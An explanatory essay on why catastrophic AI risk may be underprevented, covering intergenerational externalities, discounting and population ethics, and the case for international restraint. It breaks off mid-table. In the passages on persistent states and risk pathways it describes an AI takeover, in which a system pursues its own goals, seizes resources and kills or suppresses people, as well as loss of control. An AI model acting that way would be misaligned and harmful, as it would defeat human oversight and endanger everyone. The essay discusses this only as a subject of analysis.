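# Future generations, collective action and global institutions for catastrophic AI risk

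## The argument and the terms it uses

Some economists and philosophers argue that the world does too little to prevent a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), meaning systems at least as capable as today's most capable ones. They attribute this to incentives. A country or company that holds back a dangerous technology bears the burden itself, while most of the benefit goes to people elsewhere and people not yet born. Many who accept this explanation want international institutions to maintain restraint, which means slowing, limiting or forgoing the development or use of advanced AI to lower the risk.

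Andrew Leigh, an economist and serving Australian minister, made the economic part of this case in his Giblin Lecture at the University of Tasmania, *The economics of human extinction* (May 2026), which the Australian Treasury published. He asks why governments spend so little on preventing human extinction. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the decision, and Leigh finds one between generations because future people would bear the loss but cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue. He also finds a problem between countries, since any country that makes extinction less likely makes every country safer, and each government therefore has reason to hope that another will pay. Companies and states, he adds, gain profit or strategic advantage from AI capability, while much of the value of safety work goes to their rivals. He also notes that nobody has a long record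 from which to estimate the risk, and that voters seldom reward a government for preventing a disaster.

Leigh puts the claim in symbols. If M is the effort to reduce the risk, then MSB(M) > MPB(M), meaning that the marginal social benefit of a little more effort exceeds the marginal private benefit to whoever makes it. The risk rises with A, the stock of dangerous capability, and falls with D, the stock of defensive capacity. Markets pay well for A and poorly for D. The symbols make the claim clear, but Leigh does not measure the gap between social and private benefit.

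### Public goods, free riding and discounting

A public good is a benefit that people can enjoy without paying for it and without leaving less for anyone else. A street lamp, for example, lights the pavement for every passer-by, including those who pay no local tax. Free riding means enjoying such a benefit while leaving others to provide it, as when a flatmate enjoys a clean kitchen but never helps clean it. A collective action problem arises when each party follows its own incentives and all of them end up worse off than if they had cooperated. If the front row at a concert stands to see better, the rows behind have to stand too, and soon everyone is standing with no better view than before.

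Discounting means giving a benefit less weight the later it comes. Someone who regards 105 dollars in a year's time as worth exactly 100 dollars today discounts at 5 per cent. Applied to lives, the same rate has odd results: as Leigh points out, it makes one life today worth more than eight billion lives five hundred years from now. He writes society's welfare as

W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) u(c_t) S_t dt, with t running from now without limit,

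where E marks an expected value, ρ is the discount rate, u(c_t) is the well-being that people get from consumption at time t, and S_t equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction. A recession or a war lowers c_t for some years. Extinction sets S_t to 0 for good, and how much that costs depends heavily on ρ.

### A public good across countries and generations

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, a 2013 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines an existential risk as a danger that could bring intelligent life from Earth to an early end, or permanently ruin most of its chances of a good future. Bostrom treats safety from such risks as a public good. Even a large nation that lowers the risk captures only a small part of the value, so economic theory predicts that nations will supply too little safety. Because this safety is also "pan-generational", even a world state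 might capture only the small fraction of the benefit that goes to people now alive. Future people would gladly pay the present generation vast sums for a little more care, but they have no way to make the trade.

An invented example shows why the second step matters. Suppose there are ten equal countries, and a safety measure costs 3 units and brings a benefit of 1 unit to the living people of each country. Together they would gain 10 for a cost of 3, but a country that paid alone would lose 2, so none pays. A world government would adopt the measure. Now suppose the measure costs 30 and would also bring later generations a benefit of 1,000. A world government that answered only to the living would refuse, because they would pay 30 and gain only 10. An institution could therefore end free riding among countries and still leave later generations badly protected, unless the living care enough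 about them to accept the cost.

The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), a report funded by the Finnish foreign ministry, uses the term "temporal free riding" for the failure between generations, in which the present generation enjoys the benefits of inaction and later ones bear the consequences. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner calls the standing temptation to do this the "tyranny of the contemporary". The philosopher Toby Ord brought the idea to a wider public in *The Precipice* (2020), where he observed that the Earth will stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, long enough for millions of generations. Leigh credits him with the point that existential risk combines the difficulties of global coordination with those of intergenerational policy. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, the United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres referred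 to the book extensively in *Our Common Agenda*, the plan for his second term. Ord later addressed the institutional question directly in *What kind of institution is needed for existential security?* (2022), written for the UN's Human Development Report.

### The argument in five premises

The case for global institutions can then take this form:

1. Future people matter morally, although they do not exist yet.
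2. A catastrophe caused by advanced AI could cost them everything, because it could prevent their lives or ruin them.
3. Restraint benefits all countries and all later generations, whoever pays for it.
4. States, companies and generations supply too little restraint when left to themselves.
5. Institutions can change the incentives that lead to this shortfall.

Conclusion: concern for future people calls for international institutions that make restraint hold.

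The conclusion does not strictly follow from the five premises. It also requires that nothing smaller than global institutions would be enough, and that these institutions would not create dangers as large as the ones they remove. Someone can therefore accept all five premises and still reject a particular body. Much of the disagreement about global bodies concerns these two unstated conditions.

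Few people deny premise 1 outright. Barrett and Schmidt, in *Longtermist political philosophy*, note that most people think we ought to consider future generations, and that the open question is how far ahead the obligation reaches. Person-affecting views challenge the premise more sharply. They hold that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist in any case. On these views, extinction would still be terrible for the billions it killed, but people who never came into existence would have lost nothing. High discount rates also weaken the premise by giving later lives little weight.

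Other critics don't dispute the premise but consider it unnecessary. Leigh cites the economist Charles Jones, some of whose calculations justify spending 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing AI's existential risk even if future generations are given no weight. If Jones is right, living people already have a strong reason to want restraint. The collective action problem between countries would remain, though, since a safety measure can be worthwhile for the world's living population as a whole but not for any one government.

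Premise 2 faces a doubt about scale, as well as doubts about likelihood, which are discussed below. Derek Parfit argued that a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99 per cent, because only the former would end human history. Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden, in *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?*, accept the ethics of this argument but dispute what it assumes about population after a disaster that some people survive. The Global Priorities Project likewise concedes that Parfit seems to take the eventual recovery of civilisation for granted. This objection does little to help an opponent of global institutions, because if near-extinction would also deprive future people of most of what they stand to lose, those who care about them have more disasters to prevent.

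Premise 3 is easier to attack than it looks, because restraint also harms later generations. They would lose whatever cures and wealth advanced AI might have brought. Bostrom himself classifies it as an existential catastrophe, which he calls permanent stagnation, if humanity survives but never comes near the technological capabilities within its reach. Permanent restraint could therefore be the kind of catastrophe it was meant to prevent. Leigh also cites a model by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner in which faster growth can either raise or lower existential risk, depending on how it affects protection. So the premise holds for restraint that improves safety, which delay alone may or may not do.

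Sceptics of premise 4 can point to the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limits ozone-depleting chemicals, came into force in 1989, only a few years after scientists discovered the damage. Nearly every state has ratified it, even though it has no central enforcer and much of the benefit goes to later generations. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, attribute that success to a clear scientific consensus, available substitutes and financial help for developing countries. They think AI is harder because development moves faster, involves more varied actors and has more immediate effects on competition. Each AI company gains when its competitors improve their security but would rather avoid the expense itself, and countries are in a similar position. Still, the ozone case shows that a global public good can be supplied, so premise 4 needs support from the particular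 incentives around AI.

Bostrom raises the main objections to premise 5. A single defector could undo the benefit of all the other states giving up a dangerous line of research. Governments could also use talk of speculative dangers to excuse aggression, costly security bureaucracies or limits on civil liberties, and he thinks this could easily increase existential risk on net. The Global Priorities Project counts global totalitarianism among the existential risks, so a body with great power over states would itself need safeguards.

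### How AI might cause a catastrophe, and how likely experts think it is

People could misuse advanced AI, for example to design a pathogen or attack critical infrastructure. Developers could also lose control of a capable system whose goals differ from the ones they intended. Conflict is another risk. Leigh argues that a government with machine intelligence far beyond its rivals' might gain such a large advantage that the usual balancing between states would stop working, and rivals who feared this would have a motive to act early. Grey and Segerie add slower processes, such as the concentration of power and growing dependence on machines. They call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly 10 per cent of the world's population, and existential when humanity could never recover its full potential.

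Estimates of the likelihood vary widely. Those that Grey and Segerie collected range from zero, from the investor Marc Andreessen, to 99.9 per cent, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The AI researcher Yann LeCun gave a figure under 0.01 per cent, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave 10 to 20 per cent. These figures are second-hand, and the people quoted did not all have the same outcome or period in mind. A survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, which Leigh treats as the most informative recent evidence, asked more uniform questions of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The median answer was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording, for human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Grey and Segerie report a mean of 14.4 per cent for extinction within a hundred years, probably from the same survey. A mean so far above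 the median suggests that a minority gave very high estimates. The researchers answered in 2023, when AI systems were much weaker, and were judging an unprecedented event. Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe this century from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human values, at about 1 in 10. None of these numbers deserves much confidence. Premise 2 requires only a chance large enough to take seriously, which Andreessen and LeCun deny and most of the others on the list accept.

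### What an international body can do

"Global institution" covers bodies with very different powers, and an argument for one kind may not support another.

An international body can inform governments, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does by assessing research. The panel has no authority over what governments do with its assessments. Such information helps when states underrate a danger or disagree about the facts. A body can also set standards, as the World Health Organization does when it coordinates international rules on pandemic disease. Common standards help most when governments already want to act alike and need to agree on how.

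Some collective action problems remain because each state would hold back if it could be sure the others would too, but none can be sure. Verification, meaning checks that the others are keeping an agreement, addresses that doubt. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency do this for civilian nuclear material. If a state would prefer to break the agreement even while everyone else kept it, inspectors can report the breach, but enforcement is needed to penalize it. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions that bind all member states, although any of its five permanent members can veto them.

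Leigh is near the milder end of this range. He asks for shared norms, transparency, technical expertise and coordination, and he points to the international network of AI safety institutes, whose ten members have begun to work together on research, testing and guidance. He does not propose a global enforcer. Creating one would be difficult because, as the Global Priorities Project explains, states join agreements under international law only by consent, so a body with power to punish would need the agreement of the governments it might have to punish.

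## What future people stand to lose and what is owed to them

Governments would need a strong reason to give an international body power over themselves, and one proposed reason is what later generations could lose. Humanity might survive a catastrophe but live badly from then on, under AI systems that nobody can remove, under a dictatorship that such systems keep in power, or in the ruins of a civilisation that never recovers. Or humanity might die out, so that later generations never exist. Nearly all moral theories condemn a policy that leaves later people in misery, but they differ sharply over whether the absence of later people is itself a loss, apart from the deaths of those alive at the time.

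The philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, describe how AI could fix a bad future in place. They use the term "persistent state" for a condition of the world that would probably last extremely long once it began. Extinction is one such state. Rule by artificial superintelligence, meaning systems that greatly exceed human cognitive performance in virtually every domain, might be another. In a takeover, the system pursues goals of its own, gathers resources, and kills or permanently suppresses the people who might get in its way. In what they call entrenchment, an authoritarian country develops superintelligence first and uses it to dominate the world. Its leader could put down every rebellion with AI police and finally hand power to an AI successor with the same ideology. Software doesn't age, so the tyrant's death would no longer end the tyranny.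 The world has not yet settled into any of these states, and people can still change the odds. (Entrenchment also gives a reason against one-sided restraint, which might let the authoritarian country get there first.)

An AI takeover is hard to classify because AI systems could kill everyone and then spread through space, leaving a future that might still hold an enormous number of minds. Greaves and MacAskill think such minds could have moral status, so they treat a takeover as a bad future with a large population. That depends on the systems being conscious. If they are not, a takeover that kills everyone is simply extinction, and the disputes about people who never exist apply in full.

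### The total view and the argument from numbers

On the total view, one outcome is better than another if it contains more well-being in total, whoever has it. Creating a happy person is a gain, as is making an existing person happier, so a ruined future and one without people differ only in how much well-being is lost. Greaves illustrates this elsewhere with what she considers a fairly conservative estimate of 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) future people. Lowering the well-being of all of them by 0.00001 per cent would be about as bad as raising the chance of imminent extinction by 0.00001 per cent, since either would be a loss equivalent to a billion lives.

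Numbers like these motivate longtermism, which Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, define roughly as the view that making the distant future go better is among the most important moral tasks people now have. Greaves and MacAskill defend the stronger thesis that, in the most important decisions people now face, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future and does much more good there than in the near future. They define the far future as beginning perhaps a hundred years from now.

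Their estimate for AI has three inputs. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction, over the coming century, at 0.1 per cent, well below the median of 5 per cent in the expert surveys they cite. They suppose that $1 billion of carefully chosen spending on safety research and policy would prevent 1 per cent of such catastrophes. The $1 billion therefore lowers the risk by

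0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000, and each $100 lowers it by one in a trillion. The last input is the expected number of future people, an average of the possible numbers weighted by their probabilities. Greaves and MacAskill use three values for it.

| Expected future people | An assumption that would give this number | Value of $100, in lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Some real chance of settling space widely or creating conscious digital minds | 1 trillion |
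| 10¹⁸ | A one-in-a-billion chance of settling the Solar System, and no chance of digital minds or wider settlement | 1 million |
| 10¹⁴ | Ten billion lives a century on Earth for a million years | 100 |

The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper derives the lowest figure, 10¹⁴ future people, in another way, by assuming a 0.1 per cent chance that ten billion people a century live on Earth until it becomes uninhabitable in a billion years. Greaves and MacAskill compare AI spending with malaria bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. Even with 10¹⁴ future people, the AI spending does 4,000 times as much good, so the assumed risk and the assumed effect of the money could together be 4,000 times too high before bednets matched it. Bednets would do more good if the risk were 0.001 per cent and $1 billion removed only 0.001 per cent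 of it, because $100 of AI spending would then save 0.001 lives. Greaves and MacAskill find that combination unreasonable, though they acknowledge that others dispute the point.

Greaves and MacAskill concede that no hard data support the claim that $1 billion would prevent 1 per cent of catastrophes. When they wrote, the only major foundation focused on these risks spent under $30 million a year on them, so the value of a further $100 may have changed a good deal since. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that such calculations often assume a reduction in risk across the whole future, which no single generation controls.

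More importantly, the calculation covers the value of research and policy work but not of restraint. Restraint would delay or forgo benefits worth far more than $1 billion to living people, but it might also lower the risk by far more than that work would. On the total view, this loss would hardly matter. With 10¹⁴ future people, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a trillion lives, over a hundred times the number of people now alive. Someone who holds this view will favour even severe restraint if it makes a good long-term future more likely, and will otherwise oppose even mild restraint.

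That relies heavily on a judgement about the far future, and Greaves and MacAskill discuss how badly wrong such judgements can go. A well-meaning person in the Middle Ages who wanted to help distant generations might have backed the spread of Christianity by force, because they would not have thought of the benefits of science. Greaves and MacAskill reply that people can only act on the possibilities they know of, and that money for AI safety is more likely to make AI safer than more dangerous. This reply works less well for restraint, because a long delay can also harm later generations.

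An outcome can be better than the alternatives even if no one is obliged to bring it about. Greaves points out that people can have powerful moral reasons to protect the future without having an obligation to do so. But she and MacAskill argue that on any plausible moral theory, including those in which results are not all that matters, effects on the far future also largely determine what people ought to do. Thorstad mentions several ways to reject this conclusion. One is to hold that urgent duties to people alive today, such as reparations for past wrongs, take precedence over benefits to the distant future.

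### Lives that nobody is obliged to create

Many people don't think it is a loss when someone who would have had a happy life is never created. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, discusses a principle that captures this intuition, called the Asymmetry. Under this principle, people ought not to create someone who would certainly have a bad life, but they may create or not create someone who would certainly have a good one, provided that nobody else is affected. The usual reason given for the principle is that a person with a bad life has a complaint against whoever created them, whereas a person who never exists has no complaint.

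Judging the future by complaints alone seems to imply that people should actively encourage extinction. Any long future will contain some people whose lives are bad and who would have complaints, whereas nobody unborn would complain if humanity ended. Thomas does not find this conclusion compelling. He borrows the philosopher Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that require an act and reasons that merely justify it. On this view, the good lives in a long future can justify bringing it about despite the bad lives, but they cannot require anyone to do so.

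A similar choice arises when creating extra people would make existing people worse off. On what Thomas calls a "hard" view, people ought not to create additional happy people if doing so makes anyone who would exist anyway any worse off. On a "soft" view, they may create them or not. Neither view requires living people to make sacrifices so that future generations will exist. The case for preventing extinction must then rest on something else, most obviously the harm to the people it would kill.

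### The non-identity problem

Person-affecting views hold that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone. Derek Parfit found a difficulty in using these views to object to leaving later people a ruined future. Each person grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if their parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. A policy that slowed AI would change where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. After some generations, hardly anyone alive would have existed without the policy.

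Suppose the present generation races to build advanced AI, and people two centuries from now live under permanent AI rule. They have no political freedom, but their lives are barely worth living rather than worse than nothing. They cannot say that restraint would have made them better off, because different people would have been born instead. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. It has less force for a catastrophe within a few decades, since many of the victims are already alive.

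An invented example shows how much depends on the answer. Ten living people, each with a well-being of 10, can restrain AI by each giving up 1 point of well-being. If they do, a hundred people will live after them at level 8. If they don't, the ten still live out their full lives, but afterwards either a hundred different people live at level −1, which is worse than not living, or a hundred different people live at level 1, or nobody lives at all.

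| What follows without restraint | Total view | "Wide" and hard view | "Narrow" and hard view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hundred people at level −1 | Restrain | Restrain | Restrain |
| A hundred people at level 1 | Restrain | Restrain | Do not restrain |
| Nobody | Restrain | Do not restrain | Do not restrain |

Thomas distinguishes between narrow and wide views. On a narrow view, the hundred people at level 1 have no complaint, because they have good lives and could not have had better ones. Only the ten have a complaint, because restraint would make them worse off. On a wide view, people have to improve later lives even if doing so changes who lives them.

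Thomas sketches a theory that is both wide and hard. It adds up the effect on people who exist in either case, the effect on an equal number of later people in each outcome, and any harm the remaining people suffer by being created. In the middle row, the living lose 10 and later people gain 700, so the theory favors restraint. In the bottom row, all hundred later people are additional, so their good lives add nothing and only the loss of 10 remains. To handle risk, Thomas uses expected numbers of people and expected well-being. A hard view still gives no weight to the extra happy people who would exist if the risk of extinction were lower.

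Greaves and MacAskill consider narrow views implausible because such views make changes in identity so important. Someone already committed to a narrow view need not be persuaded by this objection, but the view has a serious drawback. It implies that freedom and subjection are equally acceptable futures for the people born into them, so long as life under subjection is barely good enough. Parfit favoured an impersonal principle, on which, if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live have lower well-being than others would have had. This principle explains why permanent subjection would be bad even if it made no one worse off.

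Another reply appeals to rights. The philosopher James Woodward argued that an act can wrong people without leaving them worse off. In his example, an airline refuses to sell a passenger a ticket because of his race, and the plane then crashes. The refusal saves the man's life but still violates his rights. Similarly, people who live under permanent AI rule would have rights to liberty whoever they turned out to be, and a generation that knowingly made it impossible to respect those rights would wrong them. Parfit answered that people who are glad to be alive might waive the right. That reply seems weak for political liberty, since a person can be glad to exist and still object to living as a subject.

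Elizabeth Finneron-Burns gives a contractualist reply. Under contractualism, an act is wrong if someone affected could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. She argues that people who will actually live could reject a principle that left them with lives barely worth living, even though they owe their existence to it, and that people alive now could not reasonably refuse to provide something better.

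Under both rights theories and contractualism, however, people who never exist have no claims. A theory can solve the non-identity problem for a ruined future and still imply that there is nothing wrong with a future without people.

### Why extinction might be bad without counting possible people

Samuel Scheffler (2012) starts from what people already care about. In *The Afterlife*, he asks his audience to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He thinks most people would feel deep dismay, and much of what they do would seem less worth doing. He expects few to be indifferent on the grounds that they would already be dead, or to judge whether the news was good by weighing the end of all joy against the end of all suffering.

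Scheffler's main example is cancer research. A cure may lie far in the future, so the asteroid would probably arrive first, and even an immediate cure would help people only briefly. Political reform, building, scientific work and raising children could also lose their point for similar reasons. Yet scientists work happily on cancer knowing that they may die before anyone finds a cure. Scheffler concludes that in some respects other people's survival after our death matters more to us than our own survival, because so much else that we value depends on it.

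Scheffler is surprised that people are so willing to work for goals that others will reach only after they are dead, though he accepts the objection that it is rational to abandon a goal known to be unreachable. The asteroid would also kill everyone's children and friends, which might be enough to explain the dismay, so he adds a case in which humanity becomes infertile and nobody dies early. If work and culture would still lose much of their point, the reason is the absence of successors.

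The thought experiment establishes less than a survey would. Scheffler says openly that he is describing his own attitudes and those of whoever shares them, and how many people do is an empirical matter. In his later book, Scheffler (2018), in *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, he argues that existing attachments give people powerful reasons to want the chain of generations to continue under conditions in which humans can flourish. Greaves, who reviewed the book, distinguishes four kinds of reason in it:

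- Interest: the value of many present activities depends on humanity surviving.
- Love: many people love humanity, and would grieve at its end as they would for a person.
- Valuation: extinction would destroy other things that people treasure, such as friendship, singing and jokes.
- Reciprocity: later people depend on us to exist, and the value of our lives depends on them.

Greaves doubts that these are an independent account. If the reasons of interest are selfish, she finds it "somewhat grotesque" to give them much weight when the happiness of quadrillions is at stake. Scheffler rejects the selfish reading, but she argues that he is then either reporting that people do care about the future or relying on the fact that future people matter, which the utilitarian already accepts. Her criticism seems right about the foundations, because a person who felt no attachment to humanity would learn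 from Scheffler only that other people feel one.

The argument's dependence on attachment may matter less for the politics of restraint, because governments answer to people who have such attachments. But it limits how much the argument can justify. Someone whose projects need successors for a few centuries has a strong reason to prevent extinction soon, but no grounds for multiplying that reason's weight by 10²⁴. Scheffler's reasons also cover a case that the total view can miss. If AI systems replaced humanity and lived very good lives, a total utilitarian might see no overall loss, while a person who loves humanity and its traditions would see a very great one.

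Finneron-Burns considers four things that might make human extinction wrong: millions of people would never be born, rational life and civilisation would end, existing people would suffer pain or death, and existing people would suffer psychological trauma. On her contractualist approach, only the last two count, because only existing people could object. If everyone freely decided to have no children and nobody suffered from it, extinction would wrong no one. On this view, an AI catastrophe that killed eight billion people would be a monstrous wrong, but the fact that it also prevented later births would not make it worse.

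In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) reply to Finneron-Burns and the philosopher Johann Frick, who both deny that the loss of potential happy lives makes extinction more wrong. Beard and Kaczmarek dispute the assumption that merely possible people have no claims. In separate work, they argue that earlier people fought, saved and built for posterity, and that a generation that ended humanity would wrong them by making those sacrifices less worthwhile. Finneron-Burns answered that this argument assumes that existence benefits later people, which she disputes. Her objection still allows a more modest version of the argument. People inherit unfinished work and institutions that others entrusted to them, and Scheffler describes members of a tradition as custodians of values for those who come next. A custodian may have a duty not to risk the whole inheritance,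 though it is hard to say how large a sacrifice that duty requires.

### Which views support restraint for the sake of future people

The total view gives the most support for restraint. Its adherents have reason to accept very strong restraint to prevent extinction or a ruined future, provided that restraint lowers the overall risk, that they do not heavily discount later lives, and that they believe the future would be good on the whole. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, make this last assumption when discussing extinction and cite philosophers who reject it, such as David Benatar. Duties to the past and Scheffler's reasons also support restraint against both dangers, but their force does not grow with the number of possible people. They rest at least partly on what the living value and what they owe the dead.

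Wide person-affecting views, rights-based theories and Finneron-Burns's contractualism support protecting future people from lasting bad outcomes, but they don't support preventing extinction for the sake of the unborn. Those who expect the future to contain more misery than happiness reach a similar conclusion because, as Greaves and MacAskill observe, better AI policy could still improve a future that will exist either way. On all these views, the case for restraint on behalf of future people depends on how likely AI is to produce lasting tyranny or disempowerment that people survive, which an estimate of extinction risk doesn't measure.

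Narrow person-affecting views support neither kind of protection if the people in the bad future would have lives worth living and would not otherwise have existed. They do support restraint to avoid a future in which people's lives are so bad that it would be better never to have lived. Thomas notes that a great many views, including ones that deny any duty to create happy people, can require the living to make sacrifices to prevent such lives.

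## How discounting changes the value of the future

An estimate of 10¹⁴ future people gives each of them the same weight as a person alive today. When governments decide what to build or regulate, they instead apply a social discount rate, a yearly rate at which they reduce the value of future costs and benefits. At the rates most governments use, the far future counts for almost nothing. Some reasons for discounting apply to money but not to lives, so whether it weakens the case for restraint depends on the reason for it.

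### The Ramsey formula

Economists usually build the rate from a formula named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who published the underlying theory in 1928:

r = δ + μg

Here r is the discount rate for consumption, meaning the goods and services people use. δ is pure time preference, the yearly rate at which well-being counts for less only because it comes later. g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and μ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If μ is 1, an extra pound does half as much good for someone who consumes twice as much. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the British government, recommend a μ of 1.25, which makes an extra pound count about 2.4 times as much for a person with half the income.

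HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the British finance ministry's guidance of February that year, uses 0.5 per cent for δ, 2 per cent for g and 1 for μ. The Treasury also adds 1 per cent for "catastrophic risk", an allowance for unpredictable disruptions that officials normally leave out of their appraisals. The total is

0.5% + (1 × 2%) + 1% = 3.5%.

More than half of this rate comes from growth. If consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, people will consume twice as much in 35 years, and an extra pound will do less for them than it does for people now. That is a good reason to discount money, but not to count later people's lives for less, because a person who is twice as rich does not lose less by dying.

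The Treasury accepts this point for health. Its February guidance discounts effects on health and life at 1.5 per cent, leaving out the part of the rate that reflects economic growth, because an extra year of life does not become less valuable as incomes rise. Freeman and Groom would abolish the separate rate, but only to make the method uniform. They would put a money value on health in each year, let that value rise with incomes, and then discount it like any other benefit. If the value rises by 2 per cent a year and the discount rate is 3.5 per cent, the present value of a health benefit still falls by about 1.5 per cent for each year it is delayed.

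The growth part can also be negative. Suppose some people survive a catastrophe and their consumption then falls by 1 per cent a year. With μ at 1, the growth part is −1 per cent, so an extra pound becomes more valuable the later it arrives. This is a reason to spend heavily on whatever would help survivors. It does not apply to extinction, because there would be no survivors to help.

### What a constant rate does to the far future

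The table applies three constant rates directly to well-being, so it leaves the growth part aside.

| Yearly rate | Deaths in 500 years that weigh as much as one death now | Value of constant well-being that lasts for ever | Value of the same well-being if it starts in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6 | 1,000 years of the present | 990 years |
| 1% | 145 | 100 years | 91 years |
| 3% | 2.6 million | 33 years | 25 years |

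The third column is 1 divided by the rate. Each year counts for slightly less than the year before, so even an endless series of years has a finite total. In *Robust Longterm Comparisons*, Ord gives the example that, at a discount rate of 1 per cent, damage that begins in 500 years and continues for a billion years is less bad than one year of the same damage now.

If an AI catastrophe could come within a decade, discounting has little effect on the weight given to the deaths it would cause. At 3 per cent, a death in ten years' time has 74 per cent of the weight of a death today. Discounting greatly reduces the weight given to the loss of everything that would have come afterwards. A million further years of human life count the same as 25 years of the present. About 95 per cent of the value of the whole future lies within the next century, which leaves 5 per cent for the far future as Greaves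 and MacAskill define it.

Discounting greatly reduces their estimate that, with 10¹⁴ future people, $100 of AI safety spending would save 100 lives. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, the million years of human life behind that figure are worth only about as much as 100 years at present, or ten billion lives. The $100 then saves the equivalent of 0.01 lives, so bednets, which save 0.025 lives for the same amount, are the better choice.

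But that result uses their low figure for the risk, 0.1 per cent. At the survey median of 5 per cent, with their other assumptions unchanged, $100 saves 0.5 lives at a 1 per cent discount rate and about 0.17 at 3 per cent. Both figures are well above the one for bednets. So discounting doesn't defeat the case for AI safety, but it removes the huge numbers that could make up for a tiny risk or an ineffective measure.

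### The dispute over pure time preference

Ramsey rejected pure time preference, calling the discounting of later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blaming it on a weak imagination. Derek Parfit reached a similar conclusion. He accepted that some discounting can be justified because later benefits may be less certain, later people may be richer, and money invested now can grow, but he argued that none of these reasons is about time itself. In his view, a harm certain to happen next century is no less bad because of its date. He allowed that people may care more about their own children than about remote descendants, but denied that this permits them to inflict grave harm on those descendants.

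The economist Nicholas Stern took the same view in his 2006 review of climate change for the British government. He set the pure rate at 0.1 per cent a year, solely to allow for the chance that humanity would not survive, which adds up to almost one in ten over a century. HM Treasury cites Stern's conclusion that pure time preference is not ethically defensible when a decision irreversibly moves a great deal of wealth from the future to the present. Its February guidance therefore tells officials to repeat the calculation with pure time preference (δ) set to zero for any project that runs beyond 50 years.

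The economist William Nordhaus, who won the Nobel prize for his work on climate change, criticised Stern's low discount rate. He argued that the rate should match the returns that people accept in markets. If other investments return 5 per cent and a government chooses a project that returns 2 per cent, it leaves later people with less than it could have given them. This argument is sound when the aim is to make future people richer, but it is much weaker when applied to extinction or permanent dictatorship, since investment returns cannot compensate people who never exist or restore political freedom to people living under such a regime.

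This part of the dispute now matters much less for ordinary British projects, because the Ramsey formula and the bond market give similar rates. Freeman and Groom calculate a rate of 1.875 per cent from a version of the formula, before any addition for a project's own risk. Long-dated, inflation-linked government bonds returned about 2 per cent in June 2026. We can't infer from this similarity how much of the bond return reflects pure time preference, because investors also expect growth.

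Another possibility is to take the rate from people's own choices, but those choices vary enormously. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites an analysis of many experiments in which adults discounted the future by about 33 per cent a year on average, while models of whole economies typically use about 5 per cent. At 33 per cent, an endless future would be worth about three years of the present. Participants in such experiments mostly chose between earlier and later rewards for themselves, which is poor evidence of how they would weigh other people's deaths.

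The economist Kenneth Arrow raised a different difficulty. A generation that gives full weight to all its successors may have to save an enormous share of its income for them. This worry is serious for restraint too, because the total view can demand almost any sacrifice from the living. Parfit answered that a limit on sacrifice should be stated directly. People can hold that no generation has to give up more than a certain amount without also holding that a death in 2200 matters less than one today.

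In 2018 Moritz Drupp and three co-authors published a survey of about 200 economists who had written on discounting. The most common answer for the rate of pure time preference was zero, the median was 0.5 per cent and the mean was 1.1 per cent. Ord says that philosophers almost uniformly favour zero. Freeman and Groom consider both zero and 0.5 per cent plausible and recommend 0.5, though they acknowledge that there is little good evidence about society's preferences. The difference, which would hardly matter for a railway, matters a great deal for the survival of humanity. At 0.5 per cent an endless future is worth 200 years of the present, while at zero its value has no limit unless something else, such as the risk of extinction, imposes one.

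### Uncertain rates and the rates that governments use

The economist Martin Weitzman showed that uncertainty about the right discount rate is a reason to use lower rates for more distant years. If the rate is equally likely to be 1 or 3 per cent, a benefit in 100 years has a weight of either 0.37 or 0.05. The average, 0.21, is equivalent to a constant rate of about 1.6 per cent. For a benefit in 500 years, the equivalent rate falls to about 1.1 per cent, because the weight at 3 per cent is almost zero and nearly all of the average comes from the weight at 1 per cent.

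Weitzman's argument concerns uncertain facts, such as future returns on investment. Extending it to the moral dispute over pure time preference requires assuming that value can be compared across moral views on a common scale, which is disputed. Under that assumption, if someone gave a 10 per cent chance to the view that the rate should be zero and 90 per cent to a rate of 1 per cent, a million years of well-being would have an average value of about 100,000 years, nearly all of it from the less likely view.

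Freeman and Groom used British consumption data from 1830 to 2025 to test the case for falling discount rates. The ordinary ups and downs in these data give little reason for rates to fall. Uncertainty about whether growth will settle at a persistently lower level gives a stronger reason, lowering the rate by 0.75 percentage points over a century. This uncertainty is about growth, so it affects the value of later consumption rather than later lives.

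The next table compares the Treasury's February 2026 rates with those Freeman and Groom recommended in June. Their "social insurance" rates are for measures such as pandemic preparation, whose benefits come mainly in disasters.

| Years ahead | HM Treasury, standard | HM Treasury, health and life | Freeman and Groom, standard | Freeman and Groom, social insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 3.5% | 1.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
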